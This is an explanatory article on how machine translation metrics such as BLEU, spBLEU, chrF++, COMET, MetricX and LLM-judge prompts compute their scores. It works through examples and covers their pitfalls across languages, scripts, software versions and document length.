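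Direction also matters, because translating into English mainly tests whether a model understands the other language, while translating out of English tests whether it can write that language. For the languages with the least text in FLORES+, Alastruey and colleagues found that Gemma 3 scored 48.1 on chrF++ when translating into English, almost level with NLLB's 49.3. When translating out of English, Gemma 3 scored 26.4 and NLLB scored 32.5. Gemma 3's score into English may also overstate its ability, if it saw the original English sentences in training. Averaging the two directions would hide most of its weakness in writing these languages.

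## How chrF and spBLEU are calculated

Anyone can calculate these metrics by hand for a single sentence. Suppose the reference is "The committee postponed the vote until Tuesday," output A is "The committee postponed the vote to Thursday," and output B is "The panel put off the ballot until Tuesday." B uses different words, and "ballot" is a slightly odd choice, but it gives the correct day. BLEU, chrF and chrF++ all score A much higher than B, even though A gives the wrong day.

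### BLEU

spBLEU is a version of BLEU, which a team at IBM published in 2002. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, started from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. BLEU measures closeness with n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive tokens. A token here is a word or a punctuation mark. For each n from 1 to 4, the program calculates a precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

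Output A has eight tokens, counting the full stop. All except "to" and "Thursday" are in the reference, so the precision for single tokens is 6/8. Four of its seven pairs of adjacent tokens are in the reference, so the precision for pairs is 4/7. Precision for sequences of three and four tokens is calculated the same way.

| Output | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
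| A (wrong day) | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 54.1 |
| B (right day) | 5/9 | 2/8 | 1/7 | 0/6 | 20.2 |

An n-gram gets credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. This limit, known as clipping, prevents a system from scoring well by repeating common words. In an example from Papineni and colleagues, the output is "the" repeated seven times and a reference is "The cat is on the mat". Ignoring capitals, "the" occurs twice in the reference, so only two of the seven tokens get credit and the precision is 2/7.

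The program then combines the four precisions:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The second factor is the geometric mean of the precisions. Papineni and colleagues chose it because precision falls steeply as n grows, so single-word precision would make up most of an ordinary average. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

BP is the brevity penalty, which is needed because precision alone would favour a system that translates only the easy parts of a sentence. If the output has c tokens and the reference has r, BP is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. For example, "The committee postponed the vote." leaves out the date and has six tokens, while the reference has eight. The penalty lowers its score from 79.5 to 57.0, which is still higher than A's score and far higher than B's. Long outputs get no separate penalty because extra words already lower the precisions.

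B has no four-token sequence in common with the reference, so p₄ is zero, which would make the whole product, and therefore B's score, zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare over a whole test set, but it is common with single sentences. Evaluators therefore use smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small number. By default, sacreBLEU, the program most researchers use, counts the first n-gram length without a match as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. B's p₄ becomes 0.5/6, which gives the 20.2 in the table. With the program's two other smoothing methods, B would get 13.5 or 28.5.

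For a test set, the program adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before dividing the matches by the n-grams, so long sentences count for more than short ones. If A and B were the outputs for two different sentences, their combined BLEU would be 34.7, although the average of their separate scores is 37.1.

A BLEU score also depends on the number of references. In Papineni and colleagues' test on about 500 sentences, a human translator scored 26 out of 100 with two references and 35 with four. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, reports that an online system's English–Finnish output from WMT 2017 scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two.

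### spBLEU and its tokenizers

BLEU needs a tokenizer, a program that splits text into tokens. Splitting at spaces and punctuation works for English, but Thai, Burmese, Khmer, Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words. An English tokenizer turns a Japanese clause into one long token that almost never matches anything. In an example from the *SacreBLEU* documentation, the same Japanese outputs score 2.1 with the default tokenizer and 14.5 with one made for Japanese. Researchers had special tokenizers for a few such languages, but not for many others.

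Goyal and colleagues introduced spBLEU with FLORES-101 to solve this problem. They kept BLEU's formula but used a single tokenizer for all languages, made with a program called SentencePiece. SentencePiece learns a fixed vocabulary of common character strings from a large amount of text, then divides new text into those pieces. A frequent word is usually one piece, while a rare word is several. The program treats a sentence as a series of characters, so it doesn't need spaces between words.

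The FLORES-101 tokenizer has a vocabulary of 256,000 pieces, learned from 100 million sentences. The researchers sampled these sentences so that a language with 10,000 times as much text as another supplied only about six times as many sentences. Sampling in proportion to the available text would have let a few large languages take up most of the vocabulary. Less than 1% of the resulting tokens were unknown to the tokenizer in every language except Tagalog, where 3.8% were.

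Goyal and colleagues wanted researchers to be able to use their experience with BLEU to interpret spBLEU scores, so they compared the two metrics in six languages. The rank correlation was 0.99 in French, Italian, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, but only 0.41 in Tamil. They suspect the correlation is lower in Tamil because the language builds long words out of many parts. Ordinary BLEU gives such a word full credit or none, while spBLEU can give credit for some of the parts.

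The FLORES-101 tokenizer had not been trained on most of the languages that FLORES-200 added. Meta's report *No Language Left Behind* (2022) describes a new tokenizer for the larger set. Like the earlier one, it has 256,000 pieces learned from 100 million sentences, but from different data. The team included extra Chinese and Cantonese text because too many characters in those languages had come out as unknown.

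The two tokenizers can therefore split the same sentence differently, which changes the score. Suppose one tokenizer keeps "Tuesday" and "Thursday" whole, while another splits both before "day". With the second tokenizer, A gains a matching token, "day", but it also becomes one token longer without gaining any matching sequences of three or four tokens. Its precision falls from 3/6 to 3/7 for sequences of three and from 2/5 to 2/6 for sequences of four. B's ending now has four matching tokens in a row instead of three ("until", "Tues", "day" and the full stop), so its p₄ is no longer zero. A's score falls from 54.1 to 51.3, and B's rises from 20.2 to 29.1.

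The effect is much smaller over a whole test set. *No Language Left Behind* reports only minor differences between the two tokenizers in the FLORES-101 languages. But researchers often compare systems that are a point or two apart, where a minor difference can change which one appears better. They should not compare scores across the two tokenizers, particularly in a language that only the newer one was built for.

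There is at least one more version of spBLEU, called spBLEU-1K. *Toucan* (2024), a paper on translation between African languages, found that the original spBLEU covered only 23 of the 43 languages in the paper's test set. It introduced spBLEU-1K, which uses a tokenizer trained on more than 1,000 monolingual sources.

Even with one tokenizer, the same spBLEU score can mean different things in different languages. SentencePiece keeps frequent strings whole, so it splits text in languages with little training text into shorter pieces, sometimes nearly into single characters. A four-piece sequence that spBLEU matches may therefore cover four words in French but only part of a word in one of these languages.

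### chrF and chrF++

chrF ignores word boundaries. The program removes the spaces and counts character n-grams, from single characters up to sequences of six. "The committee" becomes "Thecommittee", and its three-character sequences are "The", "hec", "eco" and so on. For each length it calculates precision, as in BLEU, and also recall, which is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the output. It averages each of these over the six lengths to get P and R and combines them into an F-score:

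chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. The usual value is 2, which turns the formula into 5PR / (4P + R) and gives recall twice the weight. Leaving something out therefore lowers the score more than adding something. Popović (2017), in *CHRF++*, tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2 and 3 fitted human ratings equally well, and better than 1 did. She chose 2 partly because another team had found that a system tuned with β = 3 produced sentences that were too long.

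BLEU does not measure recall because its designers expected several references for each sentence. Papineni and colleagues point out that a system could raise its recall by combining the wording of every reference, as in "I always invariably perpetually do". This is less of a problem for chrF, which does measure recall, because most current test sets have a single reference.

Without spaces, output A has 39 characters and the reference has 41. They share 36 single characters, 31 pairs, 29 sequences of three, 27 of four, 25 of five and 23 of six. Averaged over the six lengths, precision is 0.777 and recall is 0.737, which gives a chrF of 74.5. For output B, the averages are 0.420 and 0.366, which gives a chrF of 37.6.

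Some of B's score is accidental, because B shares 27 of its 36 characters with the reference mostly through the common letters that any two English sentences use. This is one reason chrF scores tend to be higher than BLEU scores. In an example from *SacreBLEU*'s documentation, a WMT 2017 system has a BLEU of 20.8 and a chrF of 52.0.

Popović suspected that chrF gave slightly too high a score to translations that people had rated poorly. She found that its scores matched people's ratings better when she added single words and word pairs to the six character lengths and averaged all eight. This version is called chrF++. Adding sequences of three or four words didn't help. On chrF++, A scores 72.4 and B scores 39.3.

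The words that chrF++ adds bring back the problem with languages that don't use spaces. Popović entered only plain chrF for Chinese in WMT's 2017 comparison of metrics, because it is not clear what counts as a Chinese word. Many evaluators use chrF++ for Chinese anyway. The program treats everything between two spaces as one word, and these long "words" hardly ever match. If none of them match, chrF++ is a quarter lower than chrF. Six Chinese characters usually span several words, so the longer character sequences also match less often than in English.

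This probably explains a pattern in Robinson and colleagues' results for ChatGPT on the FLORES-200 development sentences. In French it scored 55.4 on spBLEU and 71.3 on chrF++, but in Chinese it scored about 30 on both. Goyal and colleagues saw that spBLEU and chrF++ were related in a different way for each of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. chrF++ can still compare two systems that translate into Chinese, but it can't show whether a system is better at Chinese or at French.

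### Signatures

Post describes BLEU as a family of metrics with different settings. He scored the same German–English output from WMT 2017 using several common settings, and the scores ranged from 31.2 to 33.0. Many papers claimed improvements smaller than that 1.8-point range, and often didn't report their settings. He wrote sacreBLEU to fix this. The program downloads the references for common test sets, splits the text into tokens itself and prints a signature that records the settings, typically something like `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`.

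| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | There is one reference per sentence |
| case:mixed | Capitals matter, so "The" and "the" are different tokens |
| eff:no | The program always uses all four n-gram lengths, even if the text is too short to contain them |
| tok:13a | The tokenizer is WMT's standard one; for spBLEU this field should name flores101 or flores200 |
| smooth:exp | The smoothing is the default method, which counts half a match, then a quarter |
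| version:2.0.0 | The release of sacreBLEU |

The choice of tokenizer can change the score greatly when the text is unusual. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) deals with glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as "GERN1*", and gives an example of an output that scores 25.61 with the default tokenizer and 10.18 with none. The default tokenizer splits off the asterisks as separate tokens, which then match the asterisks in the reference.

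For chrF, the signature gives the longest character sequence (nc:6) and the longest word sequence (nw:0). If it has nw:2 instead, the metric is chrF++. The signature is useful because papers often use the names loosely. Robinson and colleagues, for instance, write "chrF" for chrF++. The WMT 2017 system that scores 52.0 on chrF scores 49.0 on chrF++, so a reader who confused the two could see a three-point difference between identical translations.

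A signature covers only the scoring. It doesn't record the prompt or whether the evaluator removed text such as "Sure! Here is the translation" from a chatbot's output before scoring.

### Synonyms, word forms and short texts

Output B differs from the reference in several places, but a single changed word can produce the same kind of error. The table adds two outputs that each differ from the reference by one word.

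| Output | Meaning | BLEU | chrF | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The committee postponed the vote until Thursday. | Wrong day | 70.7 | 88.0 | 85.9 |
| The committee deferred the vote until Tuesday. | Correct | 59.5 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| A: The committee postponed the vote to Thursday. | Wrong day | 54.1 | 74.5 | 72.4 |
| B: The panel put off the ballot until Tuesday. | Correct | 20.2 | 37.6 | 39.3 |

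"Deferred" is a good synonym for "postponed", but it lowers the score more than the wrong day does on all three metrics. For BLEU, this is only because of the word's position in the sentence. "Deferred" breaks three of the three-token sequences and three of the four-token ones, while "Thursday", which is next to last, breaks only two of each. For chrF, spelling also matters, because "Thursday" shares most of its letters with "Tuesday", while "deferred" and "postponed" have little in common beyond their ending.

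Papineni and colleagues knew about this weakness and note that a system scores much lower if it writes "East Asian economy" when every reference has "economy of East Asia". They expected such differences to cancel out over a test set, because the metric treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. With only one reference per sentence there is less variety, and the differences don't cancel out if one system paraphrases more than another.

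Differences in word form are mainly a problem for BLEU. In Finnish, *omenoiden* and *omenoitten* both mean "of the apples". BLEU gives no credit for using one in place of the other, while chrF gives about 50 out of 100 when the two words are compared alone. spBLEU may also give partial credit, depending on where the tokenizer splits them. chrF's partial credit is a drawback when a small difference in form changes the meaning, as with "possible" and "impossible".

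Spelling variants have a similar effect. If the reference has "colour" in the middle of a 20-token sentence and an otherwise identical output has "color", BLEU falls from 100 to 85.8. A wrong number in the same position would lower the score by the same amount. In languages without a settled spelling, a correct translation can lose points this way several times in one sentence.

BLEU also handles very short texts poorly. An output of three tokens contains no four-token sequence, so with the eff:no setting it scores 0 on its own even if it matches the reference exactly. For scoring single sentences, sacreBLEU can be set to skip n-gram lengths longer than the text, as chrF does by default. Each word also affects a larger share of the n-grams in a short sentence. "Deferred" lowers the score of the committee sentence by 40 points, while one changed word in the middle of 20 tokens lowers it by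 only 14.

### Why researchers still use them

String metrics are attractive mainly because their arithmetic can be checked and reproduced. A researcher can trace a surprising score by listing the n-grams that matched. With the same settings, the same output and reference always give the same score on any computer.

chrF and spBLEU also work in languages for which nobody has collected human ratings. This was why the team behind *No Language Left Behind* chose chrF++ as its main metric. They acknowledged that learned metrics had agreed better with human judges in recent comparisons, but learned metrics need training and are hard to extend to many low-resource languages. chrF needs only a reference in a written language. spBLEU also needs a tokenizer that knows the script.

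The heavy penalty for output in the wrong language is also useful. Suppose the source of the committee sentence was the German *Der Ausschuss hat die Abstimmung auf Dienstag verschoben*, and the model copied it instead of translating it into English. The copy has the right meaning, but its BLEU is 4.8, all from the full stop and smoothing. Its chrF is 11.7, mostly from single letters that the two languages share. If the source were in a different script, even those letters would not match. Low scores are a less reliable sign of the wrong language when the two languages are closely related and share a script, such as Danish and Norwegian, because they spell many words the same way or nearly so.

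## How COMET and other learned metrics produce a score

A string metric gives "deferred" little credit when the reference has "postponed". A learned metric can give more credit because it compares numerical representations of the texts, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The translation company Unbabel introduced the COMET family in 2020.

### COMET-22 step by step

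COMET-22 uses the architecture that Rei, Stewart and colleagues presented in *COMET* (2020). A tokenizer splits the source, the output and the reference into subword pieces, much as spBLEU's does, and an encoder turns the pieces into numbers. The encoder is the large version of XLM-R, which Meta trained to fill in missing words in about 100 languages. It processes the three texts separately, so the source and the reference don't affect how it represents the output.

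Each layer of XLM-R produces a vector (here a list of 1,024 numbers) for every token. The vectors depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different vectors in "river bank" and "bank loan". COMET takes a weighted average of the layers' vectors for each token, because using the last layer alone often gives scores that agree less well with people's ratings. It then averages over all the tokens to get one vector for each text: s for the source, h for the output (which researchers call the "hypothesis") and r for the reference.

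The program compares the output with the other two texts by building one long vector:

x = [h; r; h ⊙ s; h ⊙ r; |h − s|; |h − r|]

The semicolons mean that COMET joins the six parts end to end. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors number by number, and the bars mean dropping the sign of each difference. If each vector had only two numbers, with h = (0.8, 0.1) and r = (0.9, 0.3), then h ⊙ r would be (0.72, 0.03), |h − r| would be (0.1, 0.2), and x would have 12 numbers. In COMET-22, x has 6,144 numbers.

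The source vector s appears only in the comparisons. When Rei and colleagues added it on its own to one of their 2020 models, the rank correlation with human ratings rose in only 8 of 18 language pairs, by an average of 0.0009 in those 8. Because XLM-R does not line up different languages well, they expected the most useful comparison to be with the reference, which is in the same language as the output.

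A small neural network then turns x into a single number. To train it, Unbabel used WMT's direct-assessment ratings from 2017 to 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the small network and the encoder to reduce the mean squared error between the predictions ŷ and the human ratings y:

L = (1/N) × Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²

If people rated a translation 0.70 and the model predicts 0.85, the squared error is 0.0225. A prediction of 1.00 would be twice as far off, and its squared error would be four times as large, at 0.09.

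The model learns whatever patterns in x went with high or low ratings, without being given a definition of an error, so it can accept a synonym that a string metric rejects. But a single wrong word may change the average over a long passage only slightly. Unbabel's researchers tested this with pairs of translations in which one contained a deliberate mistake. *COMET-22* (Rei, de Souza and colleagues, 2022) reports that the metric scored the correct translation higher in a little over 65% of the pairs where the mistake was a wrong number, compared with 50% for guessing.

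The deliberate-mistake test used Unbabel's entry to WMT's 2022 metrics competition, which is called COMET-22 but differs from the COMET-22 that most papers use. The entry combined two models. One was of the kind described above, and the other had learned from MQM annotations to label each word as good or bad as well as to give a score. Most papers use the downloadable wmt22-comet-da, which matches only the first model, the worst of all the components in that test. On news translations from 2021, the combination agreed with experts about which of two systems was better in 74% of cases, and the first model alone in 63%. The competition results for "COMET-22" therefore make the downloadable model look better than it is.

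### CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX

CometKiwi has no reference, so it puts the source and the output into the encoder together, as one sequence. This lets the encoder relate each word of the output directly to the words of the source. The score is computed from only the vector for a marker at the start of the sequence. According to the documentation for Unbabel's *COMET* software, the 2022 version uses InfoXLM, a relative of XLM-R, as its encoder. That version was trained on the same WMT ratings as COMET-22, plus a collection of ratings made for reference-free evaluation. Unbabel later released versions with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters.

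xCOMET also marks the parts of the output that it treats as errors and labels each one minor, major or critical. It works with or without a reference. Unbabel gives an example with a Portuguese source that asks whether something can be delivered within 10 to 15 minutes. The output is "Can you send it for 10 to 15 minutes?", which asks about something else. xCOMET-XL, the smaller of the two versions, marks "you send it for" as a minor error with a confidence of 0.40, and gives the translation 0.96 out of 1.

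xCOMET marks errors much less selectively than an expert does, although its marks look like an expert's annotations. Kanojia and colleagues ran xCOMET-XL on the translation that people had rated highest for each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT25. It marked 6.77 errors per paragraph, while a human annotator marked 0.72. In the translations where people had found at least one error, it located 46% of the human-marked errors, but only 20% of its own marks overlapped with one. The excess was greatest in Chinese and Japanese, where xCOMET made about 40 marks for every human one. Counting its marks is therefore a poor way to measure quality, though they may still help a translator decide where to look.

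Google's MetricX-24 predicts an MQM penalty, so its scores run from 0 to 25 and lower is better. Google trained it on a mix of examples with and without references, so the same network can score either kind.

MetricX has also inherited some of MQM's trouble with length. In *MetaDocEval*, Dahan, Bawden and Yvon (2026) damaged translations in controlled ways, such as repeating about a fifth of the sentences in a document, and checked whether metrics gave the original the better score. When they scored one sentence at a time, the reference-free version of MetricX-24 gave the translation with repeated sentences the better score more than half the time. They think training on MQM led the model to confuse the length of a text with the severity of its errors.

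### LLM judges

GEMBA, which Kocmi and Federmann published in 2023, is a prompt that asks a language model to do direct assessment in place of a human annotator. In its simplest form, the prompt names the two languages, gives the source, the output and the reference (if there is one), and asks for a score from 0 (none of the meaning is preserved) to 100 (the meaning and grammar are perfect).

GEMBA can use any general model as the judge, so the name alone doesn't identify a metric. *Doc2FRC* (2026), a paper on document translation, used GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, while Tencent used GPT-OSS 120B with a medium amount of reasoning. The evaluator also needs a script to extract the number from the reply. *HexaBee-4B* (2026), a paper on a translation model for six languages, reports that its script for an LLM judge had treated some scores of zero as missing. Fixing this recovered 25 zeros for two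 of the systems it was compared against, which would otherwise have looked better.

With other prompts, the judge looks for errors, as an MQM annotator does. GEMBA-MQM has GPT-4 list the errors and their severity, and a script converts the severities into a score. AutoMQM, from the same year, adds examples of human annotations to the prompt. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the second version of GEMBA-MQM averages ten runs, at ten times the cost.

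The error lists that language models produce need checking. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues (2026) asked four models to list the errors in a translation, suggest a correction for each, rewrite the translation and score it, all in one reply. They then deleted any listed error whose wording did not appear in the translation being scored, and any that the model had listed twice under different severities. For Czech to German, this removed 50% of the errors listed by a Qwen model and 7% of those listed by Gemini 3 Flash. The Qwen model still averaged nearly five errors per passage after this filtering. The models' scores also cluster on certain values, much as people's do, whereas COMET-22 and MetricX can give any value in between.

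TransRubric, which Tencent introduced with its *Hy-MT3* report, adds the translation instructions to the judge's input. The judge checks the output against a list of requirements, including completeness, accuracy, terminology and adherence to the instructions. It records the type and severity of each problem, then gives a score from 0 to 100. This record makes a low score easier to act on. For example, of 5,000 translations by Tencent's previous model, 56% had at least one accuracy problem and 21% left something out or added something.

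*Hy-MT3* also reports a test of stability on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When TransRubric scored each translation ten times, the standard deviation of its scores averaged 3.3 points. When ten human annotators each scored the same translations once, the standard deviation averaged 15.6. Tencent concludes that TransRubric is far more consistent than people, but the human figure includes disagreement between ten individuals, while TransRubric's covers only repeated runs of its two judge models. Consistency also doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake in every run.

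Scores from different LLM judges aren't directly comparable, even when both are out of 100. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 92.6 on WMT26 under TransRubric and 83.5 under GEMBA. The table compares each scorer's inputs and outputs.

| Scorer | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | Source, output and reference, encoded separately | 0 to 1 |
| CometKiwi | Source and output, encoded together | 0 to 1 |
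| xCOMET | Source and output, with or without a reference | 0 to 1, and marked errors |
| MetricX-24 | Output with the source, a reference or both | 0 to 25, lower is better |
| GEMBA | Source and output, with or without a reference | 0 to 100 in the basic version |
| TransRubric | Source, output and instructions, with or without a reference | 0 to 100, and a list of problems |

### What a COMET score means

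A COMET-22 score of 0.84, which many papers print as 84, is a prediction of the rating that WMT's annotators would have given the translation. It does not mean that 84% of the translation is correct. Unbabel describes a score near 1 as a high-quality translation, but it is wrong to describe a score near 0 as one no better than chance. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) scored a commercial system's translations from WMT 2023, then replaced them with empty lines or unrelated sentences.

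| Output | English–German | English–Chinese | German–English | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial system | 0.837 | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.803 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.392 | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Unrelated but fluent sentences | 0.373 | 0.434 | 0.334 | 0.350 |
| Unrelated sentences, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.264 | 0.347 |

An empty line preserves no meaning and should get 0, but the training data probably contained no empty lines with that rating. In English–Chinese, 6 of the system's 2,075 real translations scored lower than an empty line for the same source. The score for an empty line also varies from one source to another, so the model must be using the source and the reference partly to estimate how well any system would translate the text.

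Scores for usable systems nearly all fall within a small part of the scale, probably partly because the metrics are trained to minimize squared error. When the input does not show how good a translation is, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average rating of similar translations, so predictions tend to vary less than the ratings do.

When Zouhar and colleagues replaced WMT's English–German references with heavily paraphrased ones, an older COMET model's scores dropped sharply, but the ranking of the systems hardly changed. COMET-22 accepts only one reference at a time. Zouhar and colleagues tried three ways of combining two references, and none was consistently better than using one, so it is unclear how much the second reference in a test set like WMT24++ helps COMET-22.

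#### Comparing languages

COMET-22 has learned the usual ratings for each translation direction, and these differ. In the WMT data up to 2023, average direct-assessment ratings ranged from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. The differences partly reflect how good the systems were, and may also reflect who did the rating. Zouhar and colleagues showed the effect on scores by retraining COMET without the lowest quarter of the English–Chinese ratings, which raised the average score for the same English–Chinese test translations from 0.770 to 0.789. Removing the highest quarter instead lowered it to 0.751.

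More recent figures show that comparisons between languages can go badly wrong with other metrics too. The next table uses the best-rated WMT25 translations from Kanojia and colleagues' study, with human ESA ratings.

| Language pair | Human rating | MetricX-24 (lower is better) | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | 98.9 | 5.03 | 0.650 | 0.463 |
| Czech–German | 98.7 | 3.98 | 0.550 | 0.446 |
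| English–Estonian | 88.9 | 8.26 | 0.697 | 0.564 |
| English–Icelandic | 83.4 | 7.57 | 0.647 | 0.520 |

People gave the Czech–German translations almost full marks, but xCOMET and CometKiwi both scored them lowest of the four language pairs. The human ratings are not strictly comparable across pairs either, because different annotators rated each one. Still, nobody could guess from an xCOMET score of 0.45 that these translations were excellent, and the mistranslated question about a delivery scored more than twice as high.

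The writing system can also change the score. In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) converted translations and references in five Indian languages into the Latin alphabet without changing the words. In one example, the score of a Malayalam translation that annotators had found faultless fell from 94.4 to 56.2. Average scores fell by 15 points in Gujarati, 14 in Malayalam, 7 in Tamil and 3 in Hindi, and rose by 1 in Marathi. In all five languages, COMET-22 also became worse at telling good translations from bad ones.

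They trace this to XLM-R's tokenizer, which breaks the converted text into more pieces, each less informative. Tamil, for instance, needed 78% more tokens per word after conversion. The tokenizer also treats the original scripts unequally, so ordinary text is affected too. Hindi and Gujarati are related languages with different scripts, and their average scores were 14 points apart in their own scripts but 2 points apart in Latin letters. By their calculation, script accounts for 22.9% of the variation in COMET-22 scores across the five languages. That figure is less convincing than the conversion experiment because it comes from comparing Hindi and Marathi, which share a script, with the other three languages. Any other difference between the two groups would count as an effect of script.

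Salvin and Hingmire propose a correction that adjusts the scores for each language and script so that they all have the same distribution. The order of translations within a language stays the same. With the five languages pooled, the correction raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.300 to 0.399. But it also removes any real difference in quality between languages, so a developer could not use the corrected averages to tell whether a model translates worse into Tamil than into Hindi.

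#### Models and software versions

COMET scores in papers from different years may be on different scales. Unbabel trained the earlier models on z-scores, which measure how far a rating lies above or below the annotator's average. Those models' scores can be negative and are useful only for ranking. In March 2023, Unbabel made wmt22-comet-da the default and moved to the scale from 0 to 1 (Unbabel, 2023). A score of 0.6 in a 2021 paper may therefore belong to a good system.

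The same COMET model can also give different scores under different versions of the COMET software. Version 1.1.2 is the latest that can be installed with Python 3.7, an old Python release. Zouhar and colleagues ran wmt22-comet-da on the commercial system's translations with that version and with 2.2.2. Version 1.1.2 gave 0.796 for English–German and 0.911 for English–Chinese, while 2.2.2 gave 0.837 and 0.862. The older software's score was too low for German and too high for Chinese, so adding or subtracting a constant can't fix the error.

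In tests, running the model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones was safe and, on a graphics processor, usually faster. Reducing the precision to 8 bits was unsafe because it raised the average English–German score from 0.822 to 0.852 while cutting agreement with people about which of two systems was better from 89% to 39%.

sacreBLEU's signatures had dealt with similar confusion over BLEU, so Zouhar and colleagues released sacreCOMET, a program that records the Python version, the COMET software version, the precision and the model. They had examined 417 papers and found 50 that reported COMET scores without saying which model they had used. The report on *HexaBee-4B* is a good example of full reporting. It gives the model's name and exact revision, software version 2.2.7 and 32-bit precision, and states that the printed scores are the raw ones multiplied by 100.

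### Texts longer than the metric can take

XLM-R accepts at most 512 tokens. COMET-22 truncates the source, the output and the reference separately at that length. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) notes that CometKiwi can process less text because the source and the output must share its 512 tokens. MetricX-24 accepts 1,536 tokens.

FLORES sentences are far below these limits, and WMT paragraphs usually fit within COMET-22's, but whole documents often exceed it. Suppose one system translates all of a long article and another produces the same translation but stops after 600 tokens. COMET-22 would give both the same score because their first 512 tokens are identical. BLEU and chrF would penalise the missing text.

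Evaluators can divide a document into pieces and average the scores, but each piece of the translation has to correspond to its piece of the source. If the translation is longer than the source, cutting both every 512 tokens will soon pair a piece of the output with the wrong piece of the source. *Doc2FRC* describes ways to keep the pieces aligned. In one, the evaluator adds source and reference segments to a piece until either text approaches the limit, then adds output until it is about as long as the reference. Consecutive pieces overlap by half.

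Even when a longer text fits, the metric may not use the context. Dahan and colleagues scored documents in overlapping windows of one to nine sentences. The metrics were worse at detecting missing or repeated sentences in wider windows, because the surrounding intact sentences diluted the effect. COMET-22 also reacted to the harmless change of splitting a sentence in two at a comma, scoring the original higher in 76% of cases with one-sentence windows and 89% with wider ones. They recommend windows of about three sentences as a compromise.

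Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether metrics detect inconsistency within a document. They assembled English–Korean documents from passages translated by different systems, so that names or levels of politeness could change from one paragraph to the next. When asked directly, people identified the consistent version in 87% of trials. But all 14 automatic metrics tested, including xCOMET, MetricX-24 and a version of GEMBA, gave the mixed and consistent documents nearly the same average scores. Human ESA scores didn't differ meaningfully either, so the metrics' training data may contain little information about consistency.

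### Fluent translations into the wrong language

COMET-22 has no input specifying the target language. The reference gives an indirect clue, but Zouhar and colleagues found that this isn't enough for related languages. The commercial system's Ukrainian translations scored 0.832, and its Russian translations of the same texts scored 0.807 against the same Ukrainian references. Chinese translations scored 0.540, well above the score for an empty line.

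Reference-free metrics lack even that indication of the requested language. Their only inputs are the source and the output, so a good Russian translation of an English text can score well even if the user asked for Kazakh. Kanojia and colleagues ran into this problem while making pseudo-references for WMT26. They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under several prompts, which produced up to 26 candidates for each document. Their first selection method, rank fusion, ranked the candidates once by MetricX-24 and once by CometKiwi-XL, both without references, and kept the candidate with the best average rank.

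They then ran a language identification program on the 3,277 selected translations, and it flagged 154 as being in the wrong language.

| Language pair | Documents | Flagged | Language identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Belarusian | 198 | 63 | 50 Ukrainian, 13 Russian |
| English–Kazakh | 198 | 54 | 51 Russian, 3 other |
| English–Armenian | 198 | 14 | 13 Russian, 1 other |
| English–Indonesian | 198 | 9 | Malay (identifier errors) |
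| Chinese–Japanese | 190 | 4 | Various or not reported |
| Other 11 pairs | 2,295 | 10 | Various or not reported |

Of the 154 flagged documents, 127 were transcripts of speech. The nine Indonesian flags were mistakes, because the identification program confused Indonesian with Malay. Of the 145 genuine cases, 131 were in Belarusian, Kazakh and Armenian. These three languages share a neighbouring language with far more training data. The languages don't have to be related, since Kazakh is a Turkic language and Armenian has its own alphabet.

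One of the Kazakh cases was a telephone conversation from an old film. The prompt began and ended with a request for Kazakh, but EuroLLM, an open multilingual model, replied in fluent Russian. This translation scored 1.65 on MetricX-24, where lower is better, while the best Kazakh translation, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 2.58. CometKiwi and xCOMET also ranked the Russian version first, so it would still have come first if the three metrics had been weighted differently.

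Two other remedies worked only partly. The researchers first used COMET to compare each of the top three candidates with the other two, and kept the one that agreed with them best. This reduced the flags from 154 to 87, but when two of the three were in Russian, each raised the other's score. The researchers also had GPT-5.5 correct the selected translations. With a strict prompt that named the target language, 19 flags remained, 18 of them Indonesian. However, GPT-5.5 rewrote more than 98% of the documents, although fewer than 5% had the problem.

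The solution was to penalise the wrong language during selection. The final method standardises the MetricX scores of a document's candidates, so that each score F shows how many standard deviations a candidate is above or below the average, with higher now being better. If the identification program finds the wrong language with confidence p, the method subtracts 3p:

F′ = F − 3p

In the film dialogue, the Russian candidate had an F of 0.82 and the Kazakh one 0.71. The program identified the first as Russian with full certainty, so its score fell to −2.18 and the Kazakh translation won. Over the whole collection, the method selected 162 flagged documents without the penalty, 12 when p was multiplied by 1, 5 when it was multiplied by 2, and none when it was multiplied by 3. The average MetricX score was only 0.05 points worse than without the penalty, and still better than with rank fusion.

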